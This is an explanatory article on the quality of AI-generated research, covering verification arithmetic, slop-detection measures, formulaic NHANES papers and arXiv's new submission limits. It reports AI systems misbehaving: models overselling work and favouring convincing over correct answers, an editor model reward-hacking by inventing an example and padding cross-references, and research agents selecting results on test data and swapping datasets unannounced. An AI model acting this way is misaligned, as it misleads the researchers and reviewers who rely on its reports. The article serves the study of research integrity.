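# The quality of AI-generated research and how verification filters out low-value work

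## AI-generated research and the task of filtering it

AI-generated research is scholarly work (papers, proofs, experiments, literature reviews) in which an AI system did a substantial share of a researcher's work. The system is usually a large language model, a program that writes prose and code on request, or an agent, which is such a model using tools in a loop to carry out a long task on its own. These systems now produce research faster than people can check it. Some of the output is sound, but much of it looks finished and is actually wrong, already known or useless. Filtering means separating the sound work from the rest. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects an output, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a human referee.

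### From polishing to full automation

The term "AI-generated research" covers a wide range of AI involvement. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the field up to June 2026, describes writing help that ranges from correcting grammar to drafting sections to generating whole papers. When a researcher has done the study and a model only tidies the prose, few people would call the result AI-generated. *Science* treats polishing and drafting differently. According to *抵制 AI 垃圾* (张, 2026), a Chinese translation of an editorial by the journal's editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, authors may use a model to make their text clearer or to help collect references without disclosing it. They must disclose it if a model drafted the text, and they are responsible for all of the content either way.

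Other systems do the research as well as the writing. FARS, for example, takes a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. Kong and colleagues report that it produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They put the cost of a paper from an earlier system, the AI Scientist, at roughly $15.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, left even the choice of research idea to the agents. They gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents papers, computing tools and a short statement of scope, which was sometimes one topic and sometimes a whole field. They told the agents to make real, correct, useful progress and not to stop. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks the agents had produced a large stock of notes, full-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific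 error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months, and they do not claim that all of the work is correct or new.

### How "slop" came to be used of research

In the 1800s "slop" meant food waste for pigs, and later it meant rubbish in general. *Merriam-Webster's word of the year delivers a dismissive verdict*, a news report, traces the AI sense to online communities in the spring of 2024. The software developer Simon Willison began using it on his blog that May and compared it to "spam", which had become the word for unwanted email in much the same way. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made "slop" its 2025 word of the year. In *2025 Word of the Year*, Willison (2025) quotes the dictionary's definition, "digital content of low quality", usually made in quantity with AI.

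The word "slop" reached research at about the same time. *Artificial intelligence research has a slop problem, academics say* (2025), a December *Guardian* article, opens with a recent graduate who claimed 113 papers on AI in one year, 89 of them due at a single leading conference. This complaint is about volume, and the count alone doesn't show whether a model wrote any of the papers. Thorp called his editorial "Resisting AI slop", and Phelan (2026) announced it in *First Editorial of 2026* for the association that publishes *Science*. Three weeks later, *The Atlantic* ran "Science is Drowning in AI Slop", as Price (2026) noted on the library news site infoDOCKET.

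Scholars have since tried to define "slop", with partial success. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, think it has no sharp boundary but list three typical features: it seems more competent on the surface than its substance warrants, it takes far less effort to produce than it would without AI, and anyone can mass-produce it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) sums up the scholarly accounts as low informational utility, questionable quality and formulaic style. A text's provenance is separate from its quality. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, point out that human writing may strike readers as slop and that plenty of AI writing does not.

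*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) observes that output which looks finished but lacks substance shifts the burden of verification to the recipient. That shift is the most important feature of slop in research. For someone judging research, then, a useful definition of slop is output that looks competent at first sight but leaves the reader to discover that it lacks substance.

People who work on AI safety use the word "slop" more narrowly, to mean subtly bad work that is hard to tell from good work. Obvious nonsense does not qualify, because a reader can discard it in seconds. Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, starts from the general sense and arrives at this one through his own work in mathematics. When he described a technical problem to a model and asked for a solution, the answer looked plausible but assumed in one step what it had to prove. With the better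 models of the time, he took longer to find the error. He concluded that models favour convincingness over correctness when the two conflict.

That is one researcher's experience with models long since replaced, but the problem has not entirely gone away. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a post on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt reports that current systems oversell their work and often make sloppy or incomplete output look good, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

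A commenter on Demski's post objected that an AI that produces slop is just one that doesn't work very well, so the word adds nothing. Demski replied that it depends on the feedback. People discard an idea that fails at once, but they may accept one that appears to work and fails only much later. The word seems worth keeping for work like a flawed proof that a hurried reader might accept but a proof checker would reject.

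*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) formalizes much the same idea. V is the score the verifier gives an output, and S is the output's score on the measure people care about. An output is slop if V is above a high threshold while S is below a low one. The system's "slop mass" is the probability that an output meets both conditions.

### Correct, new and useful

Gusev and Bernal Neira could not keep up with judging whether their agents' results were correct, new and useful. Every check on a piece of research has to answer at least one of these questions, and a result that passes one test can fail another. A correct proof may repeat a result from thirty years ago, and a claim that would matter a great deal if true may be false. Kommers and colleagues mention scientists who might use AI to publish a series of incremental advances, each of which could be correct and new but of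 very little interest.

Kong and colleagues note that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. A paper based on such code reports numbers that the program did produce, but its description of the method is false.

Most verifiers assess only part of a result's quality. A proof checker tests whether the steps follow, but it can't show whether anyone wanted the theorem. A literature search can help show whether a result is new, though an agent without access to the whole literature may mistake an old result for a new one. Usefulness takes the longest to judge because it depends on what other people later do with the work.

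### How much flawed work gets through

The share of flawed work among the papers a check accepts depends on three rates. The generation error rate, e, is the share of outputs that are flawed before any check. The miss rate, m, is the share of flawed outputs that the check accepts. The pass rate, a, is the share of sound outputs that the check accepts, so its false-positive rate, the share of sound outputs it wrongly rejects, is 1 − a.

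Out of all outputs, a fraction em is flawed and gets in anyway, and a fraction (1 − e)a is sound and gets in. Accepted work consists of these two groups and nothing else. The flawed share of it, the residual error rate, is therefore

**em / (em + (1 − e)a)**

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 papers arrive, with e = 0.30, m = 0.10 and a = 0.95. The check accepts 30 of the 300 flawed papers and 665 of the 700 sound ones, wrongly rejecting the other 35. Flawed papers therefore make up 30 of the 695 accepted, or about 4.3%.

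The odds that an accepted paper is flawed are e/(1 − e) multiplied by m/a. Because a is already close to 1, raising it further would help little, whereas halving the miss rate to 0.05 roughly halves the residual error rate, to 2.2%. If e rises to 0.60, the same check leaves a much larger share of accepted papers flawed, 13.6%. Volume does not appear in the formula, but it matters to people who use the research. Ten times as many papers at the original rates would put 300 flawed papers in circulation instead of 30. That assumes the miss rate stays at 0.10 under ten times the load, but tired referees would probably miss more.

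The rates also depend on what is being checked. A proof checker may have a miss rate near zero for correctness, but its miss rate for novelty is 1 because it accepts every valid proof of a known theorem.

### When checking costs less than producing, and when it does not

Checking work is often easy, and if it always were, filtering would be a minor chore. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on Jason Wei's website, gives the example of sudoku, where finding the solution means trying many candidates against the constraints, but checking a finished grid is trivial. The essay adds that engineers need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. This slightly overstates what a layperson can check, since they cannot see whether the site keeps passwords safe, but the general point holds.

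Preparation can widen the gap between how hard work is to produce and how hard it is to check. Marking a competition problem takes almost no time with an answer key, and nobody has to read a program's code line by line if test cases cover enough of what it should do. The tests only have to be written once, and every later check takes very little effort.

A lot of research is no easier to check than to produce. Following another person's data-processing program closely enough to trust it can take as long as writing one's own, so an analysis without tests takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a survey paper with hundreds of citations is presumably worse. Some hypotheses are even easier to produce and much harder to check. The essay's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence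 but which would take years to test on a general population.

AI has reduced the work of producing all of these much more than the work of checking them. FARS wrote its 100 papers in nine and a half days. A referee who spent a modest four hours on each would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to review them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of the respondents who said that AI saves them time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking what the AI produced.

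The two researchers also see a problem for peer review that extra referees would not fix. Publication systems assume that authors have checked their work before referees see it, but this first check doesn't happen when one person can produce more than they can read.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Besides cost, another obstacle is disagreement about what would count as a right answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) adopts alignment researcher Jan Leike's spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them.

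A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzzy tasks are not always hard to judge, however. People recognise buses in images very well, for example, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a patch of an image a bus.

The trouble lies with hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong and not merely uncertain. Deciding what a body of results implies is often like this. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and it took the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to make them give it up. Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields repeated work eventually corrects such errors, better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. (Their own worry is research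 on making AI safe, where the correction might come too late.)

The formula requires measuring the miss rate, m, and the type of task affects how reliably this can be done. On a crisp task, researchers can plant known errors and count how many the check misses. On a fuzzy task, the count may depend on which expert marks the answers. On a hard-to-supervise task, the experts miss the same kinds of errors as the check they are testing, so they will tend to underestimate the miss rate without anyone noticing.

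Expensive verification is a separate problem. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter singles out the tasks that are only expensive to verify and expects AI to automate them much sooner than the rest. The diet example belongs in this group, because researchers could agree in advance on what would count as a benefit but would still have to wait years for the answer.

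### The order of the checks

Most research papers mix tasks of all these sorts, so a sensible process uses several checks. Each check receives the work that the previous one accepted, and the residual error rate of the earlier check becomes the e of the later one. If a second check with the same m and a were applied to the 695 accepted papers in the example, and its misses were independent of the first check's, the flawed share would fall from 4.3% to about 0.5%. If it missed the same flawed papers as the first, the share would rise to 4.5%, because the second check would reject some sound papers and no flawed ones.

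The cheapest checks go first because the early checks cover the most papers. Submissions are screened before anyone reads them closely. Checks that a machine can repeat come next. For experiments, these compare the claims with the code and data and test them on held-out data, which the system could not access while it worked. For mathematics, a proof checker verifies the proofs. Language models can then review the remaining papers at low cost, and human experts, who cost the most, grade the papers that pass. The questions that no test can settle come last, and experts have little to rely on for these except argument and time.

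## What separates slop from useful research

Some of a paper's flaws are visible in its reference list. Others can be found only by reading the whole paper closely, going through its code and logs, or knowing what else the field has published. The flaws that are easy to catch can still be serious, but anyone who filters research also needs to know which flaws the easy checks miss.

Invented references are the easiest flaw to catch in AI-generated research. A language model can make up a title, a list of authors and a journal that all suit the sentence being cited. A reader can discover this in a minute or so by searching for the title, which is quick enough to do for every submission. A real reference that doesn't support its sentence takes longer to catch, because somebody has to read the cited paper.

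Unsupported claims are harder to spot, and Kong and colleagues warn that fluent manuscripts can conceal them. For example, a method may be described as robust in the abstract when the only relevant table, eight pages later, covers a single setting. The abstract and the table both look fine, so a reader will notice the problem only by comparing them.

### Claims that do not connect to their evidence

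Oh and colleagues tried to measure this disconnection. They define "scientific slop" as recurring failures in the links that let a reader follow a paper's reasoning from one part to the next, and they list six such failures in three groups.

Two of the measures concern structure. "Cross-section references" is the share of a paper's sections, figures, tables and other labelled objects that no other section mentions. "Macro redundancy" is the share of sentences that mostly repeat the wording of an earlier section. Two more concern argument. "Argument graph" counts key claims in the introduction whose main support comes only after them, and "citation isolation" counts sentences that cite a work without relating it to any other. The last two concern figures and examples. "Figure exposition" counts the kinds of material in the method diagram, such as experimental results, that belong in the text.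 "Evidence gap" marks a paper that has a table of results but no concrete example of an input, an output or a case.

Each score is a plain proportion. Let U be the set of units that a measure examines in a paper, and let h(u) be 1 if unit u shows the fault and 0 if it does not. The score is

**s = Σ h(u) / |U|**

If a paper has 12 labelled objects and 9 of them are never referred to outside their own section, its score for cross-section references is 9/12, or 0.75.

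The combined score is calculated by averaging the scores within each group, then averaging the three group results. If the same invented paper scores 0.25 for redundancy, its structure average is 0.50. If it also scores 0.50 for argument, 0.33 for its method diagram and 1 for showing no example, its combined score is 0.56. Evidence gap can only be 0 or 1, so a single worked example has a lot of weight, and adding one would cut the combined score to 0.39.

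To test the measures, Oh and colleagues built SciSlopBench, which contains 390 pairs of papers. Each pair matches an AI-generated paper with a human-written one, usually on the same research problem and making the same type of contribution. The AI-generated papers are 143 from the automated system FARS and all 247 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for work written mainly by AI. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the AI paper gets the worse score, with ties counting half, so guessing would give 0.5.

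They ran existing tools on the same pairs. Binoculars, the best of three text detectors, classifies text as human- or AI-written by how predictable the wording is to language models. CycleReviewer and the AI Scientist reviewer are language models that rate a full paper as a referee would.

| Measure or tool | Pairwise accuracy | AI papers flagged at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | 0.905 | 64.8% |
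| Figure exposition | 0.809 | 36.4% |
| Citation isolation | 0.793 | 44.4% |
| Evidence gap | 0.764 | 0% |
| Macro redundancy | 0.723 | 46.7% |
| Argument graph | 0.586 | 15.9% |
| All six combined | 0.859 | 27.2% |
| Binoculars | 0.687 | 23.8% |
| CycleReviewer | 0.685 | 5.4% |
| AI Scientist reviewer | 0.615 | 14.6% |

The best single measure is a program's count of the tables and sections that the rest of the paper refers to. It needs no language model, and it beats both the combined score and the automated reviewers that process the full text.

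Pairwise accuracy makes every method look better than it would in practice, though, because editors don't receive submissions in pairs known to include one AI paper. The last column, which is closer to an editor's situation, gives the share of AI papers each method flags when its threshold is set to falsely flag 5% of human papers.

Suppose 1,000 papers arrive, 300 of them AI-generated. Using cross-section references as the test would flag about 194 of the AI papers and 35 (5%) of the 700 human ones. Roughly 85% of the flagged papers would be AI-generated, but another 106 AI papers would get through. With the same number of human papers flagged, Binoculars would catch about 71 AI papers, and the combined score would catch only about 82, despite its pairwise accuracy of 0.859. The combined score probably does poorly partly because it includes the evidence gap, which is an all-or-nothing measure.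 So many human papers lack a concrete example that no threshold on that measure keeps false alarms down to 5%.

These figures also depend on how common AI papers are. If 50 of the 1,000 papers were AI-generated, the same threshold on cross-section references would flag about 32 of them and about 48 human papers, so most of the flags would be wrong.

### Authorship or quality

These results have a serious flaw as a test for AI authorship. Leading venues had accepted all of the human papers, but the AI papers had not gone through the same selection, and Agents4Science had rejected 199 of its 247. Comparing one group's published work with another's unfiltered work would probably show a gap even if authorship made no difference.

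Oh and colleagues also read the human papers from their LaTeX source, the typesetting code in which cross-references are explicit, but for 229 of the AI papers they had only a PDF and had to reconstruct that structure. Any cross-reference lost in the process would make an AI paper look more disjointed than it was. In a check of 18 papers available in both formats, they recovered a median of 20 headings from the PDFs, compared with 21 in the source. This suggests that they recovered headings well, but it is little evidence about cross-references. The published accuracies pool these papers with the FARS ones, nearly all of which came with source code, so the size of the effect is unclear.

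The best evidence that the score measures something real comes from human-written papers. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its review scores and decisions, including for rejected papers. Oh and colleagues scored 1,177 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and converted each score into a probability of AI authorship. Papers that referees rated 2 had a probability of 26%, compared with 12% for those rated 9. In each of the nine years, rejected papers looked more AI-like than accepted ones more often than chance would predict. The text detectors mostly showed the opposite relationship.

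The early years matter most because AI authorship can't explain a pattern in papers from 2017. In another 691 submissions to ICLR 2026, papers with worse slop scores tended to get lower ratings for soundness and contribution as well as presentation, so the link is not just about writing quality.

The link is still modest. "Better than chance" is a low bar, and a fall from 26% to 12% across almost the whole rating scale leaves a lot of overlap between good and bad papers. The ICLR result is also evidence against using the score to identify AI-written papers. If badly connected human papers get high scores too, a high score justifies reading a paper more carefully but is a poor reason to accuse its author of using AI. Pairing AI papers with *rejected* human papers on the same problems would separate the effects of authorship and quality much better.

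### Repairing the reasoning or only the score

The measures locate each fault, so a model can try to fix it. Oh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, revise every AI paper in the benchmark for up to three rounds under several sets of instructions. When asked only in general terms to improve the paper, the model left most of the faults in place.

Another set of instructions, "slop-aware revision", gave the editor a definition of each fault, advice on repairing it and a list of places where it occurred. The editor never saw the scoring formula or a target. It was told not to invent examples or add pointless cross-references, but it did both. In one paper, it deleted a repeated sentence along with four citations, which brought the redundancy score to zero. In another, where no other section mentioned a particular table, it added cross-references to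 three sections, three tables and two figures throughout the conclusion. Most of them didn't describe what they pointed to. A third paper lacked a concrete example, so the editor invented one about a rubber ball falling five metres, which appears nowhere in the experiment records.

Oh and colleagues call this reward hacking. The label fits the outcome, although the editor had no score to maximize and a list of complaints was apparently enough to cause the behavior.

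Their own method, SciSlopHarness, used the same editor but added a reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5. The reviewer compared each changed paragraph with the original manuscript, the experiment outputs and the code, and reversed any unsupported change. This time the editor cut the repetition and kept the four citations. It added one reference to the neglected table, in the sentence whose claim the table supports, and stated what the table shows. Where the records contained no example, the editor acknowledged in the revised paper that its claims rest on aggregate results.

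The distance between the AI papers and the human average, summed over all six measures, was 1.78 before revision. The best general revision reduced it to 1.40, and the harness reduced it to 0.52, which is 63% lower than the best general revision. Slop-aware revision raised it to 2.31 by overshooting the human level on three measures.

The comparison was not quite even, because only the harness could edit images and the scoring for its papers counts an admission that no example exists as half a fault. Without the two affected measures, the distance still falls from 0.76 to 0.31, or 59%, so the main result holds.

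Choosing between the two procedures by score alone would have favored the one that damaged papers. Removing the reviewer but keeping the definitions and locations brought papers closer to the human level than the full harness did, with an average distance of 0.11 against 0.17 on the measure used for this test. But without the reviewer, 23% of the rounds broke a rule meant to preserve the paper's content, such as its citations and reported numbers, while none did under the full harness.

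Even the full harness does not change the experiments. If the authors chose their data badly, the write-up will be clearer, but the comparison will still be bad.

### Badly chosen data and comparisons

A paper can back every claim with a table and still mislead readers if it reports only the one comparison out of twenty that came out well. Readers can't tell from the text that the other nineteen were run.

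Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this kind of fault in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from start to finish. They invented a task so that neither system could have been trained on it. In this task, a program has to work out the hidden rule that determines which sequences of coloured shapes are acceptable. The researchers then tested for four faults separately.

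To test how the systems chose benchmarks, the researchers gave each one 20 datasets of graded difficulty, with meaningless names and in random order, and asked it to pick four. They also showed it the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The systems tended to pick datasets with high previous scores or the first few on the list. They did not favour the datasets on which their own methods did well, which a researcher trying to cheat would have picked.

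To check whether the systems peeked at test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that hadn't seen those labels should then score at most 80% or 70% on average, so a higher score would suggest peeking. Neither system peeked, but both sometimes made up a dataset or used only part of the one provided, without saying so in their papers. The systems' choice of performance measure could also depend on the order in which the instructions listed the options, and sometimes a system replaced the measure the user had asked for.

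The worst fault was in how the systems chose which experiments to report. Both used an internal score that took test results into account, and both favoured experiments that did well on the test even when their training or validation results were weak. A held-out test protects against overfitting only if nobody uses it to choose which results to report. If ten versions of a method are equally good and their test scores differ only by luck, the highest score overstates how well the method works.

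These are 2025 systems, and newer ones may well choose better. The more lasting finding is that these faults are easier to detect with access to the logs and code. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether a piece of research contained one of them. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when given the logs and code as well. A human expert might get more out of the paper alone, but even an expert can't find a discarded experiment that the paper never mentions.

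### Correct results that teach nothing

The most fundamental defect is that the work wasn't worth doing. Even if the data is real and the calculation is right, a reader may learn nothing useful. To notice this, the reader has to know the existing research and how people could use the answer.

Papers based on open health data are the best-documented case. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, or NHANES, collects interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from around 10,000 Americans in each two-year round. The data are free to download, and free software extracts and analyses them. The latest round has over 700 variables, which makes about 245,000 possible pairs. If none of those pairs were related, around 12,000 would still pass the usual test of statistical significance, which lets through 5% of null results. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge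 to research integrity and trust in science*, describes how enterprising groups seem to exploit this by building a matrix of variables, correlating them and looking for significant results, without starting from a hypothesis.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that link a single predictor to a single health condition and found 341. An average of 4 a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The papers covered 138 conditions and 169 predictors, which could be paired to produce more than 23,000 papers. Swapping the predictor and the outcome would produce still more. One paper in the collection treated C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, as a possible predictor of gum disease, and another treated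 it as the outcome.

Some of these results are probably false. Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a significant association and none correcting for the other 27. Suchak and colleagues applied the correction that a single team would have needed if it had tested all 28 predictors itself. The method they used, Benjamini–Yekutieli, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one:

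**adjusted p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / rank**

Here m is the number of tests. With m = 28, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. The paper on muscle mass reported p = 0.008, well below the usual limit of 0.05. That p-value is tied with another paper's for ranks 14 and 15, and using rank 15 gives 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15, or about 0.059, which is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant after the correction. Two of the papers had tested the same predictor, physical activity, and only one of their results did.

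The right value of m, the number of tests to correct for, is debatable. Counting only the published associations leaves out null results that went unreported, so 28 is probably too low. That would make the threshold too lenient, although the correction is strict and can reject real associations. A result that fails it isn't necessarily false, but it is less well supported than the paper claims.

Some of these papers also use data selectively, as the automated systems did. Suchak and colleagues found that 10 of 14 papers on one index of inflammation used only some of the available years. Two of those 10 studied diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, though the survey had the necessary data for 1999 to 2020. There may be good reasons for such choices, but unless a paper explains them, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried several date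 ranges and kept the one that gave the result they wanted.

The 13 surviving depression papers are the clearest examples of correct results that teach little. One links depression to low vitamin C intake. People who eat badly may become depressed, depressed people may eat badly, or poverty may cause both. NHANES recruits new participants for every round and doesn't follow the old ones, so its data can't show which came first. Depression also has many causes that interact, and a study of one predictor at a time can't show how, even if it adjusts for age, sex and smoking.

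Nobody has shown how many of these papers AI wrote. Suchak and colleagues did not test for it and explicitly avoid attributing individual papers to paper mills, businesses that sell mass-produced manuscripts to people who need publications. The jump from 4 papers a year to 33 came in 2022, but chatbots became available only at the very end of that year, so ready-made software and pressure to publish must account for some of the growth. AI has since made the process much faster. In *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, Barnett and Spick (2026) report that they could produce a plausible new paper in 30 minutes without a human hypothesis or interpretation.

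The pattern extends well beyond NHANES. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) used publication trends from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many papers would use each of 36 health datasets. Nine datasets far exceeded their forecasts, and the titles of papers using them became increasingly formulaic. In 2025, 23,005 papers used these nine datasets, 11,577 more than forecast. Among papers using CDC WONDER, an American database of public-health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69% in three years.

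The papers in excess of a forecast may include good ones, because the number of papers using a dataset can also grow for legitimate reasons. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a coordinated paper mill from many individuals using language models separately. In some datasets, Barnett and Spick estimate that mass-produced papers outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one, but across all nine datasets together, the excess is about as large as the expected output.

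Even harmless papers do damage in these numbers. Spick and colleagues find them "simply not very interesting" individually, but together they add false discoveries to the literature and bury the genuine ones. Peer review has not stopped this. Byrne and Stender (2025) point out in *More science friction for less science fiction* that all of the papers Suchak and colleagues examined had passed it. A referee who reads one such manuscript sees a respected dataset, a standard method and a significant result, but can't see the repetition without looking at many of the papers together. Byrne and Stender therefore want editors to consider more than statistical significance and ask whether a hypothesis is plausible and relevant in context.

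Spick and colleagues suggest that the scientific community could treat any result of the form "the association of A with B in population C, using open dataset D" as already available online and decline to publish it, since anyone can run the query. In *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025) similarly question papers that republish extracts from the Global Burden of Disease study, whose supplementary files already contain the numbers.

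Such a rule would also block some useful work. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, quote the editor-in-chief of *PLOS One* as saying that its rejection rate for papers of this kind rose from 40% to 94%. They find 94% high and worry that journals will shut out exploratory, early-stage research along with the slop. The rejection rate alone can't settle whether this is happening, because it doesn't measure how many of the rejected papers deserved publication. Ide and Nakayama also warn against mistaking inexperience for bad faith. Byrne and Stender, like Suchak and colleagues, accept that some single-factor results have scientific value.

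The publishers PLOS and Frontiers still consider NHANES studies, but only if the authors add something, such as experiments that test the result's robustness or data from their own institution. If a link between vitamin C and depression held up in a second population, the finding would be stronger, and the authors could not have shown this by running another query on the same file.

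## Screening submissions before review

PLOS and Frontiers can apply their rules on NHANES papers before any referee sees a manuscript. At this stage, repositories, journals and conferences can also limit how many papers one person submits, check that the works a paper cites exist, estimate how much of the text a model wrote, require authors to disclose their use of AI, and punish authors who plainly haven't checked their work. These measures don't involve close reading, so they can reduce the number of papers that need it but can't establish that a paper is right.

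### How arXiv tightened its rules

arXiv is a repository where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields post preprints, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is in scope and meets basic scholarly standards, but they don't referee it. Data & Society published a graph from Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, that shows the rejection rate rising after the release of ChatGPT. Worse papers would explain the rise, but so would stricter moderators.

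In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless they had already passed peer review. According to The Decoder, this was not formally a new rule, because arXiv had never listed either type among the content it accepts and moderators had let them in at their discretion. The change did not affect ordinary research papers, though arXiv said it might do the same in other fields. It spares moderators from screening papers that a model can write without running experiments, but good surveys now have to wait for a journal or conference to accept them.

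Until January 2026, a new author could submit with just an academic email address. Since then, a new author has needed an endorsement from an established author, according to Gault (2026), reporting for the technology site 404 Media.

In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit model output without checking it. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the threshold to CERN Courier (2026) as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include citations of papers that don't exist and remarks the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator flags the paper, a section chair independently confirms the evidence, and the author may appeal. A single offence leads to a ban, and afterwards the author can post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has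 already accepted.

The high threshold protects honest authors from being banned on a guess about their prose style, but it also means that an author can avoid the ban by deleting the chatbot's remarks and checking the references, however poor the paper is. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the policy but warned that arXiv may find it impossible to police at scale. The ban could still deter people whom moderators would never catch.

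Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026) announced the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a temporary measure while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific submitters, but only case by case. The new limit covers every field. A separate rule, which The Insider (2026) dates to 2024, allows each person to have up to three papers under consideration at once.

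According to The Insider, a paper counts only against the quota of the person who uploads it. Papers that moderators decline still count because they took up moderators' time. A paper still waiting from the previous month doesn't count against the next month's quota. A separate rule limits replacements of an existing paper to one a week after the fifth version.

### What the limit can and cannot do

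arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* gives 26,646 for September 2025, which means that submissions grew by 30% in the first of those two years and by 51% in the second.

Submissions grew somewhat less earlier in the year than in September. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports 230,322 submissions for January to August 2026, 27% more than in the same months of 2025. The Insider reports that submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while submissions elsewhere doubled.

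Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of volunteer moderators at between 150 and 300. September's submissions therefore came to between 135 and 270 per moderator, and Boboris adds that the submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Some of the papers take very little time to reject, though somebody still has to open each file. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, one of arXiv's editorial leaders, described a four-page paper with fifty subsections, some of them empty.

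Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. If he is right, a limit on submissions per person targets the right people.

However, figures for mathematics suggest that the new limit will not reduce total submissions much. Nee and colleagues counted each author's papers, including coauthored ones, from January to August of each year. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of authors with at least five papers rose from 2.45% to 3.80%, and the share with at least ten rose from 0.21% to 0.49%. The new limit would let one person upload 16 papers in eight months, so many of those with at least ten would never reach it unless they submitted several in the same month. Some of the papers counted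 were also uploaded by a coauthor, which wouldn't use up the author's own quota. Authors in the artificial intelligence category may submit more, but in mathematics much of the increase seems to come from many people each submitting a little more.

It is also uncertain how much of the growth AI caused. Nee and colleagues built a weighted mix of 18 other arXiv archives that had closely followed the mathematics archive up to the end of 2025. For January to August 2026, this mix predicted 42,113 entries in mathematics, but there were 47,127, or 11.9% more. When they repeated the exercise for other archives, mathematics stood out the most of the 15 that met their criteria, which would happen by chance one time in 15. The timing fits the explanation that models had recently become good enough to help with proofs. But the 11.9% covers only growth beyond what the other archives predicted, so if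 AI increased submissions in those archives too, the comparison subtracts that part of its effect.

The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different coauthors submit papers. This does little harm when a collaboration has dozens of members and good papers. A paper mill could do the same, though it would need an endorsement for each new submitter.

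A conference can close this gap by counting every paper a person coauthors toward that person's submission limit. However, the conference might then reject a student's only paper because a supervisor's name is on too many. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, 2025) examines the fairness of such rules mathematically and proposes an alternative. In case studies, this alternative was more equitable than existing methods, including the one used at CVPR 2025, a large computer-vision conference.

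The limit also delays honest, productive researchers, and Xataka reports that some scientists now ask whether posting a preprint is worth a wait of months. Jones (2026) writes in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that the cap has sharpened the debate about protecting the scientific literature. One alternative is to post the extra papers elsewhere. RMF24 describes a site called Hexagon that collects "pre-preprints", AI-generated papers that people have yet to verify and understand. This reduces the workload of arXiv's moderators but leaves verification to Hexagon's readers.

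### Checking that the references exist

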